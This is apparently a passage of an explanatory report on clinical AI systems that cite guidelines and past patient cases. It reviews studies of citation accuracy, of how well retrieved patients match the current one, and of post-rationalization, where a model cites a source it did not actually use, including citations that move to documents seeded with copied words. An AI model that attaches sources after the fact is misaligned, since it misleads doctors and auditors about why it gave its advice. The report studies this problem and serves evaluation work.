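| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
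| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the models gave an exact quotation for at least 90 percent of their claims. The bottom three often left claims without a citation or altered the words they were supposed to copy. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so a reader couldn't tell which quotation belonged to which claim. The bottom three are all lightweight models, but so is GPT-5-mini, which came first.

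A quotation can be exact without fully supporting the claim it is cited for. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and gave exact quotations for 645 of them. The quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399 and didn't support the other two at all. In one answer, it advised taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting date. Quoting Case 1147 for the drug when the advice also includes a dose is the same failure.

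Most of Opus 5's shortfalls (347 of 401) were additions of this kind. In 40 others, it made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, and in nine it extended advice to a broader group of patients. These two kinds of error could be harder to spot than additions, because the quotation covers the right subject. For example, changing "carfilzomib was an option" to "the board recommended carfilzomib" would overstate the recommendation.

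Some of the gap between models comes from sentence length. Opus 5 put more than half of its quoted claims into sentences of at least 35 words, and longer sentences contain more details that the quotation has to support. But even among sentences shorter than 25 words, its quotations fully supported only 59 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.4.

The scores were also low partly because the instructions asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1 to 54.0 percent and GPT-5.4's from 75.6 to 88.2 percent. A developer can get much better citations by changing one sentence of a prompt, but almost half of Opus 5's claims would still lack full support from the quotations.

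The scores also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labeled 70 examples themselves and agreed with the judge on about 90 percent of them. Grok 4.3 judged the same answers more strictly and found full support for 30 percent of Opus 5's quoted claims and 64 percent of GPT-5.4's. The large difference between the two models remained.

Claims that fail the last check aren't necessarily made up. The researchers asked a language model to search the guideline sections for the missing evidence and copy it out, and software confirmed that the copied words appeared there. This raised Opus 5's score to 85.1 percent. Nobody separately checked whether each new passage completed the support, so the figure may be somewhat high. Still, it suggests that Opus 5 mostly made claims that the guidelines supported and then chose quotations that were too narrow. The search also found fitting quotations for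 sentences that had already been written, so a good quotation can't rule out post-rationalization, in which a system reaches its answer first and attaches a source afterwards.

A claim supported elsewhere in the guideline is better for the doctor than an invented one, but the two look the same because both come with a genuine quotation that covers only part of the sentence. The doctor can tell them apart only by opening the guideline, which the quotations were meant to make unnecessary.

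Zhang and colleagues point out that a claim can be fully supported by a guideline and still be clinically wrong, because the guideline may be out of date. Their test conditions were also favorable, because the questions were written from the same guidelines the models received. Real questions could go beyond the available material and lead to lower scores.

### From guidelines to patient records

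The funnel results come from guidelines, but the main one probably applies to cited patients too. Opus 5's usual mistake was to put several facts into one sentence and quote support for only some of them. Case citations make the same mistake easy, since a single line about Case 1147 may include an age, two relapses, two earlier drugs, a new drug and a dose.

The percentages may not apply to case records. Guideline recommendations are written in edited sentences, while a patient's history is spread over months of letters, full of abbreviations and findings that are corrected in later letters. Omitting one word can turn "no evidence of heart failure" into "evidence of heart failure". But a case record is much shorter than a guideline, and a system could display the relevant part in full.

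No one appears to have published a measurement of how accurately clinical systems report the past patients they cite. The closest evidence concerns summaries of current patients. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize cancer patients' records from institutions including Stanford and University Hospital Essen. Clinicians' average ratings of the summaries ranged from 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5 across institutions. The models' recommendations for what to do next scored lower, with averages from 2.0 to 3.6.

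This is moderately encouraging, since describing Case 1147 is closer to summarizing than to recommending. But an average rating doesn't measure how often summaries contain errors, and a summary with one wrong drug might still get a four. Yim and colleagues also found that experts often gave high ratings to texts that differed substantially from their own reference versions. There may be several good ways to summarize a patient, or the raters may have overlooked omissions.

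Some omissions happen before the model writes anything. For two of the collections, the researchers gave the models only each patient's 30 most recent notes. If a system prepared Case 1147 this way and the only heart scan was in an older note, every sentence of the summary could be true, yet the doctor would learn nothing from it about the patient's heart.

Automated checking against patient records seems feasible. VeriFact, a system that checks statements against electronic health records, reached 92.7 percent agreement with clinicians, according to Ahmed and colleagues. This figure doesn't establish how often systems misreport patients' cases, but a hospital could use such a tool to measure that.

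Case memories add another source of error because a language model often rewrites the notes before storing them. If a model filled each of HemaGuide's nine fields correctly 98 percent of the time (a hypothetical rate), and the errors were independent, about 17 percent of records would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁹).

A mistake at this stage is particularly hard to find. Suppose the patient in Case 1147 stopped lenalidomide because of a rash, but the model recorded that the myeloma had stopped responding to the drug. The system would then match this patient with people whose disease resists lenalidomide, and its citation would accurately report the stored record. The citation would also pass an exact-quotation check against the stored text. In HemaGuide, that text includes reasoning that a model wrote on the tumor board's behalf, so a word-for-word quotation could be text that no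 doctor wrote.

Ahmed and colleagues' system gives some idea of how a model handles a false record. When they inserted 15 incorrect statements into its evidence, the language model still answered correctly in 12 cases. It repeated the error in two others, both about treatment. One of the false statements was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease for which they are standard treatment. Ahmed and colleagues emphasize that a reader could trace every false statement through its citation. But this helps only if the reader can then check the statement against a more reliable source, which for Case 1147 means the original notes.

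Their method of building the store requires each fact that a model extracts from an abstract to come with a quotation from that abstract. A hospital could apply the same safeguard to patient notes, so that "stopped responding to lenalidomide" would be stored with the sentence it came from, and a reader would see that the sentence mentions the rash. The hospital could also have doctors check every field in a random sample of stored cases against the original documents. HemaGuide already stores the location of each source file, so its developers could run this test without waiting for any patient's outcome.

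## Whether the cited case influenced the recommendation

The system could report Case 1147 accurately and still have chosen carfilzomib for some other reason. A language model may choose the drug based on what it learned about myeloma in training, then cite a retrieved patient who received it. The citation would look the same as if the patient's record had led to the recommendation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

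1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document helped cause the model to make the statement.

Post-rationalization violates the third condition. In Wallat and colleagues' example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. Nobody can tell from the answer whether the model used the document or relied on what it had already learned. To find out, someone has to change the model's input and see whether the output changes.

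### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a language model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They took short phrases from its answers, added each phrase to a document that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57 percent when the search had returned it and the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it.

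The 57 percent figure is the rate at which one older model made the error in a test designed to provoke it, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs in ordinary use. Later papers often misquote it as a finding that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a factual question and five retrieved passages, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and left the cited passage in place.

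In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract that rate:

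Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage with the planted words, and P(cite | control) is the share in which it cites the passage in the same position without them. The difference is the effect of the planting.

In the main test, the control rate has to be zero. Taking out the four words restores the original prompt, and the model, which ran without randomness, then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. The results for the four sets of questions were:

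| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Attr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control made a large difference in another version of the test, where Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, 100 percent of answers cited the passage, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answers already cited. With the planted words, 79 to 90 percent of the new answers cited it somewhere, a rate that would have suggested widespread post-rationalization if there had been no control.

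Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The training didn't make the citations more faithful. Two agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, were statistically indistinguishable from the original model. R-Search was slightly worse, though the difference was clear only on RAGTruth (5.9 percent, compared with 2.9 for the original model). The study could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The result makes sense because an agent earned the reward for a correct answer even when its citation was wrong.

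Some moved citations may not be post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words of the answer, so a model told to rely on the passages could be following its instructions by citing it. The original passage may also have produced the answer, even if the citation later moved away from it. But the test shows that four matching words can be enough to change which source a model cites. Records of myeloma patients share many more words than that, including the names of the same few drugs.

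### How a small model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of citations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to start a citation. Researchers call this technique activation patching.

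Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's internal numbers at the second "Uganda" encoded that the document had mentioned it. Copying the numbers at that one word from one run to another could restore or prevent the citation. The numbers at the point where the model gave its answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected.

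Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the relevant components by 20 percent, which restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the answers. This suggests that the model produces its answers and its citations by partly separate processes. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

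If a clinical model worked in the same way, it might cite Case 1147 because that record, like the current patient's, names lenalidomide and daratumumab. Matching drug names is a reasonable way to find a relevant patient, but the citation wouldn't show that the past patient's treatment had affected the advice.

### Answers that come from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the retrieved passages determined a model's answer. They replaced a date or other number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number must have taken it from the passages. If it still gave the original, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

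Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of classifiable answers came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was 1.2 percent for the smallest model and 13.3 percent for the largest. Size isn't the only factor, because Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate but wasn't the largest of the six models.

The four larger models cited passages for 89 to 100 percent of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for their other answers. Because Abbas and colleagues had replaced the original number in every passage, none of the passages cited for these answers contained it. In one example, the passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model correctly answered 1037 and cited two of them.

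### Larger models and clinical text

These rates come from small models answering factual questions, and they may not apply to the best current models or to treatment advice. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested a larger model, GPT-5.2, and the much smaller Qwen-3 8B by removing an important passage from questions that require combining several facts. GPT-5.2's share of correct answers fell from 69 to 48 percent, and Qwen-3 8B's fell from 58.5 to 28.5 percent. The passages influenced both models, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell less, perhaps because it had learned more of the answers in training.

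The study of approval decisions more closely resembles the use of precedents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol may not have followed the past cases in that study because the written rules were enough to decide each request. Stronger models may likewise not follow Case 1147 when a guideline already covers the patient.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) examined clinical text, using 203 questions that compare treatments, each with the clinical trials needed to answer it. The researchers replaced the treatment's name, in both the question and the trials, with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials and drew the conclusions their results supported. Without the trials, the models expressed uncertainty more often. When "SIM card" replaced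 the treatment's name in one trial, a model suggested that the term might mean a flat, absorbable material.

The trials therefore strongly influenced the answers. This is good for citation faithfulness but alarming for safety, since a model that follows whatever it reads will also follow a bad precedent. However, Mo and colleagues didn't test citations or individual patients' records, and their models had no competing source of evidence about the altered treatments.

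The Beijing pneumonia study comes closest to testing the influence of past patients on treatment advice. Removing the past cases from the full system lowered its score, so they affected the advice on average. But a doctor can't tell from an average whether a particular cited patient affected a particular recommendation.

### Testing the influence of Case 1147

A hospital could test this by rerunning the recommendation with altered inputs. Because many systems add some randomness, it would need to run each version many times. There are three useful alterations:

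- Remove Case 1147. If the advice stays the same, the case wasn't necessary for it.
- Replace Case 1147 with another patient's record of similar length. This keeps the number of cases constant, so a change in the advice can't come merely from having fewer of them.
- Change the treatment in Case 1147 and leave everything else alone. If the advice moves toward the new treatment, the system is responding to what doctors did for that patient.

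The hospital should make these changes after the search. If it deleted Case 1147 from the case memory instead, the search might return the next most similar patient, who may also have received carfilzomib. In a system like HemaGuide, the hospital would also have to rebuild the joint summary of past cases.

Suppose the system recommends carfilzomib in 18 of 20 runs with Case 1147 and in 17 of 20 without it. The case seems to raise the rate by five percentage points, from 85% to 90%, but with so few runs, the true effect could plausibly range from a 17-point decrease to a 27-point increase. With 400 runs of each version and the same percentages, the range would narrow to an increase of about 0 to 10 points.

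Even the small test shows that the system usually recommends carfilzomib without the case, but this doesn't mean the case had no influence. Suppose the hospital changes the treatment in Case 1147 to a regimen based on pomalidomide, another myeloma drug, and the system recommends carfilzomib in only 6 of 20 runs. The drop from 18 to 6 is too large to plausibly be chance, so the system responds to the treatment in the record, even though something else would usually lead it to carfilzomib without the record.

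If the system instead kept recommending carfilzomib in 17 or 18 runs, the citation would look like post-rationalization. The hospital should also check what the system cites in those runs. If it still cites Case 1147 as a reason for carfilzomib, the citation no longer matches the patient's record.

The treatment has to be changed everywhere it appears in the case. Abbas and colleagues at first altered the passages but not their titles, so a model could still get the true year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be answering from memory. When they corrected this, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. In Case 1147, "carfilzomib" might appear in the board's decision, a later treatment history and the reasoning that a language model wrote on the board's behalf.

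The new treatment also has to be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, or an antibiotic as a treatment for myeloma. Neither result would show that the model ignores believable records.

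### When the guideline would have been enough

Removing a source can be misleading when another source supports the same advice. Suppose that a guideline and Case 1147 would each be enough for the system to recommend carfilzomib, and that the hospital tests every combination:

| What the system receives | Runs recommending carfilzomib |
| --- | --- |
| Guideline and Case 1147 | 18 of 20 |
| Guideline only | 17 of 20 |
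| Case 1147 only | 17 of 20 |
| Neither | 5 of 20 |

Removing both sources shows that the recommendation depends heavily on having at least one of them. Removing either one alone changes the result by only one run, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Jain and Vedam found 51 questions for which the search had returned at least two supporting passages. In seven of them, removing either passage left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong.

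Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same problem in long documents that repeat a fact, for example in a chart and again in the text. For questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, they covered the place where the fact was supposed to be, and the model still answered 94 percent correctly. When they covered every copy they knew of, it answered 53 percent correctly. Across four models, 41 to 56 percent of correct answers stayed correct when one copy was covered but not when all the known copies were.

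Yuan and colleagues point out that covering up copies of a fact can show whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model read. Changing the treatment in Case 1147 partly avoids this problem, because the guideline and the case then disagree and the advice can follow only one of them. But this test measures how the system handles a conflict that wasn't there when it wrote the original advice.

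### Tools for tracing an answer to its sources

Several tools try to measure each source's contribution automatically. The simplest removes one source at a time, so it fails in the example above. *TracLLM* (2025) discusses this weakness and describes Shapley values as a remedy. A source's Shapley value is the average difference that adding it makes, taken over every possible order of adding the sources one by one.

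In the example, adding Case 1147 before the guideline raises the number of carfilzomib runs from 5 to 17, a gain of 12. Adding it after the guideline raises the number from 17 to 18, a gain of 1. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 6.5 runs. The guideline also gets 6.5, and together they account for the full increase from 5 to 18. This split is fairer than one run each, but it comes from a rule for dividing credit and can't show which source the model relied on.

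Testing every combination soon takes too many runs to be practical. Three cases, a guideline and two research abstracts have 64 combinations, or 1,280 runs at 20 runs each. ContextCite, a widely used tool, needs fewer runs because it removes random groups of sources and fits a simple formula to the results. It can still give repeated evidence too little credit. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on documents with copies of a fact, the expected source received only about a third of the credit it received without copies.

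The influence of a model's training is harder to test, because nobody can easily remove what the model has learned. If the system recommended carfilzomib in 16 of 20 runs without either source, a tracing tool would give both sources low scores, even if they fully supported the advice.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them a mix of passages from those texts and passages the models hadn't been trained on. The researchers adapted four tracing tools, including ContextCite, to tell the two kinds apart. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The tools' rankings of the passages also changed after the training. A low score could mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

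Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of detecting answers that came from memory. They scored each method by how often it rated a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. One of the best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, and it averaged 0.79. A program that checked whether the passages supported the answer averaged 0.51. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks must fail because models choose citations that agree with their answers. But in their test the passages no longer contained the original number, so a careful check should have caught the mismatch.

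Even the best method isn't ready for a hospital. At most 45 percent of the answers it flagged came from memory. It makes these errors because it detects whether a model could have answered from memory, even when the model used the passages instead. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. A hospital using one of those models would have to rely on rerunning the advice.

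### Whether the doctor needs to know the cause

A doctor could object that the cause of the advice doesn't matter if the source supports it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes between sources that support a statement and sources that helped produce it, and treats both as useful. Doctors often remember a dose and then look it up to make sure. If the system recommended carfilzomib without consulting a source and then cited a guideline that recommends it for this kind of patient, the doctor would have as good a reason to prescribe it as if the recommendation had come from the guideline.

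This objection is convincing for guidelines but weaker for past patients. A guideline recommends some treatments over others, whereas a case memory of 2,000 discussions probably includes similar patients who received different regimens. A system that had already chosen carfilzomib could then find Case 1147 to support it. If it had chosen pomalidomide, it could probably have found a different case, and the doctor would have seen only that one.

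HemaGuide reduces this problem by searching for similar patients before it makes a recommendation, so the search can't favor patients whose treatment matches the advice. The model might still mention only the retrieved patients whose treatment matches its recommendation. Showing the doctor every retrieved patient and the treatment each received would prevent this, without anyone having to work out what caused the recommendation.

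The objection fails for someone investigating an error. Suppose the current patient receives carfilzomib and their heart failure gets much worse. If Case 1147 led the system to recommend the drug, the hospital can correct or withdraw that record and look for other patients whose advice relied on it. If the system recommends carfilzomib in 17 of 20 runs without the case, withdrawing the record will achieve very little, because the next patient with heart failure would probably get the same advice citing a different case. The hospital would instead need to change the model or its instructions, or add a rule that checks for heart failure.

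To find out which repair it needs, the hospital must be able to repeat the original run. Besides the list of retrieved cases, this requires the exact text that the final model received, the settings and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then. Asking the system why it chose carfilzomib can't replace the rerun, because its answer would be another explanation that might not reflect how it made the choice.

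Even perfect reruns would show only how often the advice changes, not what happened in the run the doctor saw. A hospital could learn more by changing the treatments in the cited cases for a few hundred past patients before adopting the system. If the advice rarely changed, the hospital could warn doctors that the cited cases are illustrations and probably not the reason for the recommendation.

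## Whether the cited patient is similar in the ways that matter

Even if Case 1147 is reported accurately and influenced the advice, the patient in it may differ from the current patient in the respect that should decide the treatment. The current patient has heart failure, and a doctor can't tell from the citation whether the patient in Case 1147 had it too.

Which similarities matter depends on the decision. Heart failure matters a great deal when choosing between myeloma drugs, while eye color doesn't. A text search won't weight features by their relevance to the decision unless someone designs it to.

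### Similar texts about different patients

An embedding mostly captures a text's subject. If a patient's history has several hundred words on myeloma and three on the heart, those three words may barely change the embedding.

Even a word that reverses a sentence's meaning can have little effect on its similarity score. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models listed for this example rated the negation as closer, and the ninth rated the two equally. In a larger set of everyday sentences, the negation was rated closer to the original than a sentence people judged nearly equivalent in about 23 percent of cases.

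Embedding models can also score medical phrases with opposite meanings as similar. According to *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarity scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. All three scores are above HemaGuide's threshold of 0.7, although scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

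A search for similar radiology reports can miss a decisive detail. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, tested whether a general embedding model would place a report closer to one that agreed with it on a given detail than to one that didn't. The model was right 52 percent of the time for the size of an abnormality and 66 percent for the side of the body; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a program that merged findings with a similarity above 0.9. Even at that strict threshold, the program could merge a new abnormality in the left lung with one in the right, so the researchers added a list of pairs it must never merge.

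Developers can also train an embedding model to reflect such details. Prabhu and colleagues at the radiology software company Qure.ai wrote a formula that scores how well two reports agree. It gives the presence and size of a finding more than twice the weight of its side (left or right). After training on these scores, their model ordered 99.6 percent of artificial test examples correctly. The improvement was smaller on real reports. When matching a CT scan's findings to a conclusion, the model ranked the correct conclusion first 43 percent of the time, up from 31 percent before training.

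A hospital could train a model to give heart failure more weight in the same way, but someone would have to decide beforehand that it mattered. The right weight would also differ between drugs, since heart failure is a stronger reason to avoid carfilzomib than to avoid many other treatments.

Missing information also makes it hard to tell whether two patients are similar. If Case 1147's notes don't mention the heart, the patient may have had a healthy one, or the doctor may have left out a known problem. The formula in *QureRadEmbed* treats a report of "no fluid around the lung" differently from one that doesn't mention fluid, but ordinary cosine similarity has no rule for this distinction.

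### Scoring Case 1147

Hematologists wrote a ten-point scale, called the clinical case similarity score, to check HemaGuide's search results. Doctors use it to rate how similar two patients are, and it plays no part in the search. The table applies the scale to the invented example, assuming that an age gap of two years earns full marks.

| What the score compares | Case 1147 and the current patient | Points |
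| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease (0 to 3) | Both have multiple myeloma | 3 |
| Phase of treatment (0 to 2) | Both have relapsed twice | 2 |
| Earlier treatments (0 to 3) | Both have had lenalidomide and daratumumab | 3 |
| Age (0 to 2) | 66 and 68 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 |

Zoller and colleagues count two patients as similar if they score at least eight out of ten. Case 1147 scores ten, but the score leaves out the heart failure, kidney function, and side effects of earlier drugs. Even a difference that the score includes may have little effect on the total. If a large age gap earned no points, a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same disease and treatment history would still score eight and count as similar.

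The scale is a sensible summary of what the search is supposed to find. But doctors who use it to check the search can't detect errors in anything the scale leaves out.

The published check is also small. Zoller and colleagues say that it covered leukemia, lymphoma and myeloma, but they list detailed scores only for the top five matches to each of two patients, one with myeloma and one with leukemia. Ten retrieved cases can show that the search sometimes works, but not how often it fails.

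No one knows how HemaGuide's cosine scores relate to doctors' judgments of similarity, and the developers haven't yet formally calibrated the threshold of 0.7. To do so, they could have doctors rate a few hundred pairs of patients with a wide range of cosine scores, then choose a threshold above which doctors considered most pairs similar enough to be useful.

HemaGuide's expanded question and final call both include the current patient's other illnesses, so the model may still take the heart failure into account and identify carfilzomib as risky. But if the summary of the precedents omits the heart health of the patient in Case 1147, the model can't determine whether the earlier board faced the same danger.

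*MED-COPILOT* searches for similar patients by combining embeddings with a keyword match that emphasizes diagnoses, coexisting illnesses and important treatments. A past patient with both myeloma and heart failure should therefore rank higher for the current patient, though how much higher depends on the weight given to the keywords.

### Comparisons with clinicians' judgment

*Empowering PET imaging reporting with retrieval-augmented large language models* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches 211,813 reports on PET scans from one Korean hospital. PET scans use a radioactive tracer to show activity in the body, such as a tumor's use of sugar. The researchers asked the system to find and summarize cases similar to 19 reports from routine practice, and three nuclear medicine physicians rated its answers for medical relevance.

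All three raters gave favorable ratings to 16 of the 19 answers (84 percent), which Choi and colleagues later round up to "nearly 90%". With so few queries, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 94 percent. One failure was a search for cases like a scalp angiosarcoma, a rare cancer that starts in the lining of blood vessels. The system always retrieved the five most similar reports, even if none was very similar. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors would find such a system most useful for rare cases.

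An overall relevance rating doesn't show which features the search matched well. Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, tested ten features separately. They used the notes of 4,267 Czech breast cancer patients and chose ten as reference patients. For each reference patient, three clinicians rated how similar five other patients were on each feature. The researchers then compared the clinicians' rankings with those of several older text-matching methods.

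They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. These are some of the results for one of the best methods:

| Feature | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Type of treatment, such as chemotherapy or surgery | 0.62 |
| Treatment strategy, such as palliative care | 0.47 |
| Type of tumor | 0.37 |
| Side effects | 0.23 |
| Medical history | 0.16 |
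| Medication | 0.15 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.62 means that the method and the clinicians order about 81 percent of pairs the same way. For medical history, where a breast cancer patient's heart failure would probably appear, they agree on 58 percent of pairs, not much better than chance. Zelina and colleagues describe the predictions for six of the ten features, including the bottom three in the table, as mostly random.

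This study is the closest published evidence on whether a search would take the current patient's heart failure into account, and its results are discouraging. But it covers only 50 pairs of patients, and newer embedding models may do better. The clinicians also disagreed about side effects, allergies and social history, so there was no clear standard for judging a search on those features.

Clinicians may also want a case other than the closest match. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-day pilot in which clinicians rated the usefulness of retrieved cases from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't want the highest possible ratings because they thought very high ratings might mean the system was repeating what clinicians already knew. They had chosen the embedding model because it was the best of its type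 at predicting long hospital stays, but a model that does this well may not be good at finding children who need the same treatment.

### Whether similar patients improve predictions

Other researchers test similarity by measuring whether the retrieved patients improve a prediction, instead of asking clinicians. Several find that counting shared words or concepts works better than comparing embeddings. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *TreatRAG*, predicted hospital prescriptions by retrieving past patients whose records shared the most words with the current patient's. With the language model BioMistral, this gave an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 for three methods based on embeddings. For predicting deaths and readmissions, *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) got its best results by counting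 the medical concepts that two patients shared in their latest two visits. Its explanation is that concepts close in meaning can carry very different risks. Septic shock, for example, is much more deadly than sepsis.

*Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA* (2025) also favors overlap, in this case between coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the similarity, so doctors may disagree with the result.

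Neither these comparisons nor the Beijing pneumonia study tested similar past patients against randomly chosen ones, so they don't show that similarity is what helps. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a different task in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. In some runs, they also gave it the summaries and outcomes of five past patients.

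The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the averages across 11 types of cancer:

| What the model read | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| The patient's own summary | 0.858 |
| The same, plus five similar patients | 0.818 |
| The same, plus five random patients | 0.809 |

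Adding similar patients' cases was no better than adding random ones, within a margin the researchers set before the final test, and both made the predictions worse. A stronger embedding model found patients whose cases were more useful than random ones, but predictions were still best with the patient's own summary alone.

The search partly worked, since the share of deaths among the five similar patients predicted the current patient's outcome fairly well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.72. But the current patient's own summary was much more informative, and the model seemed to give that summary less weight when it was also given the number of deaths among the similar patients. A treatment recommender that behaved this way could give too much weight to three past patients who received carfilzomib and too little to the current patient's heart failure.

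Predicting death is a different task from choosing a drug, though, and discharge summaries may be unusually informative about who will die soon. In the pneumonia study, past cases improved the recommendations. A larger model in Zhan and colleagues' study lost less accuracy from the added cases, but it didn't benefit from them either.

### What lawyers and ethicists look for

Lawyers have long argued about whether an earlier case should guide a new one. They distinguish a precedent by pointing to a difference between the two cases that is a reason to decide the new one differently. Kevin Ashley's *Modeling Legal Argument* (1990) describes HYPO, a program that distinguishes precedents in trade secret disputes.

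HYPO compares cases along a fixed set of dimensions, each of which can strengthen or weaken one side's position. For example, a company's trade-secret claim weakens as it tells the secret to more outsiders. When one side cites a precedent, HYPO looks for ways that side's position was stronger in the earlier case than it is now. It also looks for counterexamples, similar cases that the other side won.

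The two-year age gap between the myeloma patient and the patient in Case 1147 is no reason to choose a different drug. The myeloma patient's heart failure is a reason if the earlier patient had a healthy heart, because the argument for carfilzomib is then weaker than it was in Case 1147. If the earlier patient had the more serious heart condition and the board chose carfilzomib anyway, the difference would make the precedent stronger. A cosine score doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how far apart two texts are and doesn't show which treatment the difference favors.

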